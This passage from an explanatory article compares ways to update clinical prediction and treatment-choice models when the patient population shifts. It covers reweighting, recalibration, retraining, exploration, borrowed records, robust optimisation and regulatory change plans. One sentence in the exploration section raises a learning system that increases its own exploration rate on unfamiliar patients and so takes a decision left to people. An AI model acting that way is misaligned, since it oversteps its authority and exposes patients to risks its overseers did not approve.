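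For each split they built one model from all the records with equal weights, one from the new patients alone, and one from all the records with the old ones reweighted. They capped the weights at 1 because counting a record several times makes a model look more certain than it is. The cap also prevents an old record from counting for more than a new one, even if that kind of patient used to be rare.

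The main measure of the models' performance was calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread out as widely as the real ones and below 1 when predictions are too extreme. At a slope of 0.77, patients whose predicted odds are ten times the average have actual odds about six times the average.

| Split | New patients available | Slope, new patients only | Slope, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
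| Partial | 20,000 | Further from 1 | 0.98 |
| Partial | 73,660 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Complete | 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Complete | 67,678 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The standard formula gives a minimum of 33,123 patients for building such a model, so 20,000 were too few. At the registry's average rate, 20,000 patients would include only about 42 cardiac arrests. In the partial split, reweighting added old records with a total weight of 44,283, which roughly tripled the usable data. With 73,660 new patients, the old records were no longer needed, and using them made the slope slightly worse.

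In the complete split, every old record got a weight of almost zero, so the reweighted model was the same as the model built from new patients alone. The model that weighted all records equally had the worst slopes in this split, but it was the best at ranking patients by risk in the partial split.

Elayan and colleagues recommend reweighting routinely, even when nobody knows whether the population has shifted, because they see no penalty, but their partial split shows a small penalty (0.92 against 0.95). They also scored each model on new patients whose data had helped build it, though they corrected statistically for the resulting optimism, and all the data came from one registry.

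### Recalibration

Recalibration keeps the old model and corrects its predictions. The simplest version changes one number so that the average predicted risk matches the average outcome among new patients. Logistic recalibration also changes the slope. Models often need this. An American model of deaths in intensive care overestimated the risk for Japanese patients more than twofold until researchers recalibrated it on Japanese data.

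Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, compared recalibration with reweighting in 2,592 simulated scenarios, each run 200 times. In the hardest set they describe in detail, a quarter of the records came from the target population. The rest came from a population with a different average for one covariate, a different effect of that covariate, and about twice as many events:

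| Method | Median calibration slope | 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Target patients only | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Correct the average | 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Reweight | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.93 |
| Correct the average and the slope | 0.95 | 0.72 to 1.24 |

Correcting both numbers came closest on average, but the results varied so much that a hospital doing it once could easily end up worse off than with reweighting. When the simulated populations were four standard deviations apart, all the weights fell to zero and reweighting did worse than either kind of recalibration. The simulation favours recalibration more than it should, because the simulated risks followed a straight line on the log-odds scale at every value of the covariates, so a model fitted to one population extrapolated correctly to the other. Nobody knows whether this holds for real patients.

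Recalibration also changes nobody's treatment if it applies the same correction to both drugs, a problem that studies of risk prediction don't reveal. To change any decision, a hospital has to correct each drug separately, which requires new patients on both. Estimating one drug's recovery rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 new patients on that drug.

Even a separate correction can make treatment choices worse. On the ward with the bent line, the old model predicts that B is 6 points worse than A on average among the new patients, when B is really 1.2 points better. Adding 7.2 points to B's predicted benefit at every age corrects the average. But it also raises the age at which the model switches from B to A from 54 to 67, so patients between those ages now get the worse drug, and those over 68 still do. The loss rises from 16 to 24 recoveries per 1,000 new patients.

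### Retraining

Retraining re-estimates all the model's parameters. Fine-tuning starts from the old network and adjusts only part of it, often the last layers. The early layers turn the covariates into features, and the last ones combine them. Adjusting only the last layers needs fewer patient outcomes than full retraining, but it can't recover a distinction that the early layers discard. If those layers give a 75-year-old and an 85-year-old the same features, both will still get the same drug.

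This table assumes that the hospital randomises the drugs and has unlimited outcomes from the new patients, so the losses come only from the method:

| What the hospital does | Recoveries lost per 1,000 new patients if the line continues | If it bends |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old policy | 0 | 16 |
| Correct the average for each drug | 0 | 24 |
| Fit a new straight line to the new patients | 0 | 11 |
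| Fit a flexible curve to all the patients | 0 | 0 |

The new straight line does better than the old one for the new patients, but it recommends A below age 57 and B above, roughly the reverse of what younger people need. When the younger patients come back in spring, the ward would lose 67 recoveries per 1,000 of them, compared with none under the old policy. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026) faced the same concern in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, with a network that outlines blood vessels in eye scans. The network had been trained on healthy eyes and failed on diseased ones, and they had to ask how to train it on diseased eyes without making it worse on healthy ones.

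They conclude that the right strategy depends less on the source of the shift than on how badly performance has fallen. This makes sense for scans because an expert can label a new scan correctly whatever caused the shift. Clinicians never see the outcome of the drug they didn't give, so the source matters more for treatment decisions. Old outcomes are still correct after a covariate shift but may be wrong after a concept shift.

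Recent experiments on prediction suggest that moderate retraining helps and that retraining more often isn't always better. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) replayed six years of emergency visits, from 2018 to 2023, through a model trained on 2016 and 2017. Without retraining, the model's average AUROC was 0.875. Retraining every six months raised it to 0.893, and every three months to 0.892.

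Discarding past data can harm a model's performance more than the shift does. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a method for predicting suicide risk that combined past and current data, while guarding against drift, had a mean AUROC of 0.815, against 0.763 for a model trained only on current data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes similar findings from a study of feedback loops, in which a model's predictions change the care that produces its next training data. In that study, retraining on the full history was more robust than making small updates on recent cases.

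Retraining sometimes barely helps. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used supply-chain data from the Covid-19 pandemic to test models that give a set of likely answers. In one task, quarterly retraining raised the share of sets containing the right answer by 18.9 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In another task, the share rose from 0.0% to 2.2%.

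An update can also improve predictions on average but harm a particular group of patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied updates that add a new kind of data that only some patients have. Prediction improved overall, but the update pushed patients without the new data down the alert lists. A hospital that responds to an influx of older patients by adding a frailty score would run this risk, because staff don't score everyone.

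Some evidence favors mixing the methods. Over six years, a national American model of kidney injury did better when its developers updated it based on monitoring, which led to one retraining and two recalibrations, than when they retrained it every year. In Toronto, a shift detector similarly triggered the simulated retraining.

### Clearing the buffer or resetting the network

Clearing an online learner's replay buffer makes sense after a concept shift that affects everyone, but after a covariate shift it discards records that are still correct. Keeping only a window of recent cases also discards them, but more slowly.

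Rebalancing is gentler. Suppose a buffer holds 9,000 old cases and 1,000 new ones, and the designer draws half of every training batch from each group. New patients then make up half of each batch immediately, instead of after 125 days, and each new case counts nine times as much as an old one. By the formula above, the buffer's effective sample size falls from 10,000 to 3,600, so the fit becomes noisier. The buffer also still contains outcomes only for the drugs the old policy chose.

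Designers can also reset the network by training a new one from random weights on the whole buffer, which addresses a loss of plasticity without discarding any records. The new network will perform poorly at first, so the old one should stay in use while the new one trains.

### Exploring again with older patients

The ward's old records don't show which drug is better for the 40% of new patients who are over 68. If the straight-line trend continues past that age, drug A is better for them by 12 points on average. If the trend bends, drug B is better by 4. An 80% chance of telling these two cases apart requires about 150 patients on each drug. At 16 such patients a day, enrolment takes 19 days, and the last 30-day outcomes arrive a month later.

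The hospital could give B to fewer patients, but the comparison would then take longer. The table assumes that everyone gets A while the last outcomes come in, that the study reaches the right answer, and that the influx lasts a year:

| Share given drug B | Days to an answer | Recoveries lost in a year if the line continues | If it bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0 | 234 |
| 10% | 83 | 10 | 50 |
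| 50% | 49 | 18 | 25 |

Cautious exploration is only cheaper if the old policy happens to be right. An equal split has the smallest worst case.

The table counts every lost recovery equally, which leaves out much of the ethical difficulty. A frail 83-year-old has less reserve than a 50-year-old, so the wrong drug may do more damage. Some older patients are confused or have dementia and can't consent. Patients who take part in the exploration bear its risks, while most of the benefit goes to later patients.

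Giving everyone A is also an experiment, since the only evidence for it is how 60-year-olds responded, but nobody learns from it. Excluding frail patients from exploration would protect them from randomisation but leave them with a policy learned from less frail people. The same kind of exclusion caused the mismatch in drug trials.

Research ethics offers a partial answer, which is that doctors may randomise patients when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. This wouldn't allow the learner to give patients with poor kidney function a drug known to be dangerous for them, however uncertain its estimates are. Within those limits, the ward could randomise only patients whose doctors have no preference, begin with the least frail, and let an independent committee stop the comparison early. Each of these measures would delay finding out which treatment is better for the frailest patients,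 so the committee would also have to decide when to include them. A learner that raises its own exploration rate when unfamiliar patients arrive would be making that decision, which should be left to people.

### Borrowing another hospital's records

When incoming patients suddenly become older, a hospital may be able to borrow records from another that already treats many people over 68. Elayan and colleagues tested borrowing between hospitals with the Swedish registry. The hospital in Lund had 6,718 patients, and the other centres had 159,903. At the national rate, Lund would have had about 14 cardiac arrests, far too few to fit a model with seven covariates. Every method that used the national records did better than a model built from Lund's alone. In their simulations, borrowing helped most when local data were scarcest. It raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 at the smallest sample size, and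 by less than 0.01 at four times that size. Swedish heart centres follow shared guidelines, though, so borrowing may work better there than elsewhere.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift*, describe a method for choosing treatments that suits the ward in its first month. It takes one dataset with covariates, treatments and outcomes, and another with covariates only. The donor hospital's records could be the first dataset and the ward's new arrivals the second. An outcome model learned from the donor records predicts how each new patient would do on each drug, and the same records, reweighted, correct the model's errors. The estimate is right if either the outcome model or the weights are right.

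The method assumes that patients with the same covariates respond alike in both places, and that the donor's doctors chose drugs only for reasons in the records. The second assumption failed in the earlier frailty example, where doctors gave drug A mainly to sturdy patients, which made its lead look like 16 points when it was really 4. An error of 12 points in the same direction would make A look better for the over-68s even if the line bends. Borrowed records are therefore most useful for ruling out large harms and for showing which comparison the ward should run itself.

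### Policies made robust in advance

The cautious policies described earlier come from distributionally robust optimisation, in which the designer draws a boundary around the old population and looks for the policy with the best worst case inside it:

max over π of [ min over Q of Σ Q(x) · Δ(x) · d(x) ], with Q within distance ρ of the old population

As before, Δ(x) is the benefit of drug B at age x, and d(x) is +1 where the policy π gives B and −1 where it gives A. A common measure of the distance of Q from the old population P is the KL divergence, Σ Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

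Mandal used a radius of 0.4, which covers a shift towards any two thirds of the old patients. A shift to only the 47-to-61 group, 40% of the old population, has a divergence of 0.92, so it falls outside that radius. The real influx has an infinite divergence because it includes ages that the old population lacked. Mandal's other setting, for a measure called CVaR, protects against a population made up of any 30% of the old patients, so it covers the shift to the 47-to-61 group.

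The method still wouldn't help the ward choose its standard drug. If everyone gets B, the worst 30% are the oldest, for whom B is 1 point behind A. If everyone gets A, the worst 30% are the youngest, for whom A is 13 points behind. So the cautious choice is B, the same as the ordinary one, which is wrong for the new population if the line continues. The method guards against harms that already appear in the old records, where A's advantage for older people was barely visible.

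The advantage of the cautious policies in Mandal's welfare-to-work experiment is weak evidence about older patients, because the counties hardly differed in age. The simulation instead made the programme help better-educated people in the training counties and hurt them in the test counties, which is a concept shift that the formula doesn't cover. The cautious policies also won in the training counties, so part of their advantage may come from a steadier fit to 1,200 records rather than from protection against a shift.

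Concept shift needs a separate limit on how much outcomes can change. In *Factored DRO*, Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022) let the designer set one limit for changes in who arrives and another for changes in how patients respond. They found that methods with a single joint limit can fail when outcomes are yes or no, like recovery, because they increase the weight on every bad outcome equally, which leaves the policy unchanged.

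Separate allowances don't remove the difficulty entirely. With a KL allowance of 0.02 for outcomes, drug A's recovery rate of 72% could fall to 63%, and drug B's 68% to 58%. A stays ahead, and equal allowances never change the order of two yes-or-no recovery rates. The policy changes only if the designer trusts one drug less. Suppose A leaves the body through the kidneys and keeps the allowance of 0.02, while B gets 0.002. B's worst case is then 65%, which is better than A's 63%. Mu and colleagues mention allowances for each treatment but warn that these leave users with many more settings to choose. In a hospital, a pharmacologist could probably set them better than a programmer.

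### What a deployed system may change by itself

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices agree on updates with it in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that a company submits a plan with its marketing application and can then make the listed changes without another application. Other changes can still require a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The agency issued the current version of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider set out at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. The EU has postponed the Act's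 high-risk duties, so they don't yet apply. Under either approach, a manufacturer would have to describe an online learner's updates, and perhaps its exploration, long before the influx of older patients.

### Matching the remedy to the shift

Old records can't show whether a shift is covariate or concept at ages they don't contain, so the table treats those cases together.

| Do old and new patients overlap? | Type of shift | Outcomes within days | Outcomes after weeks or months |
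|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Covariate | Keep all records and retrain on old and new together; rebalance the buffer | Reweight old records from the new covariates now; retrain when outcomes arrive |
| Yes | Concept | Drop or discount outdated outcomes in the affected group; retry drugs the learner had ruled out; retrain | Set a separate allowance for each drug; begin a randomised comparison; recalibrate each drug as outcomes arrive |
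| No | Either | Randomise between acceptable drugs at the new ages; fit a flexible model; keep the younger patients' records | Leave the choice to doctors; borrow records from a hospital with such patients; randomise where doctors have no preference |
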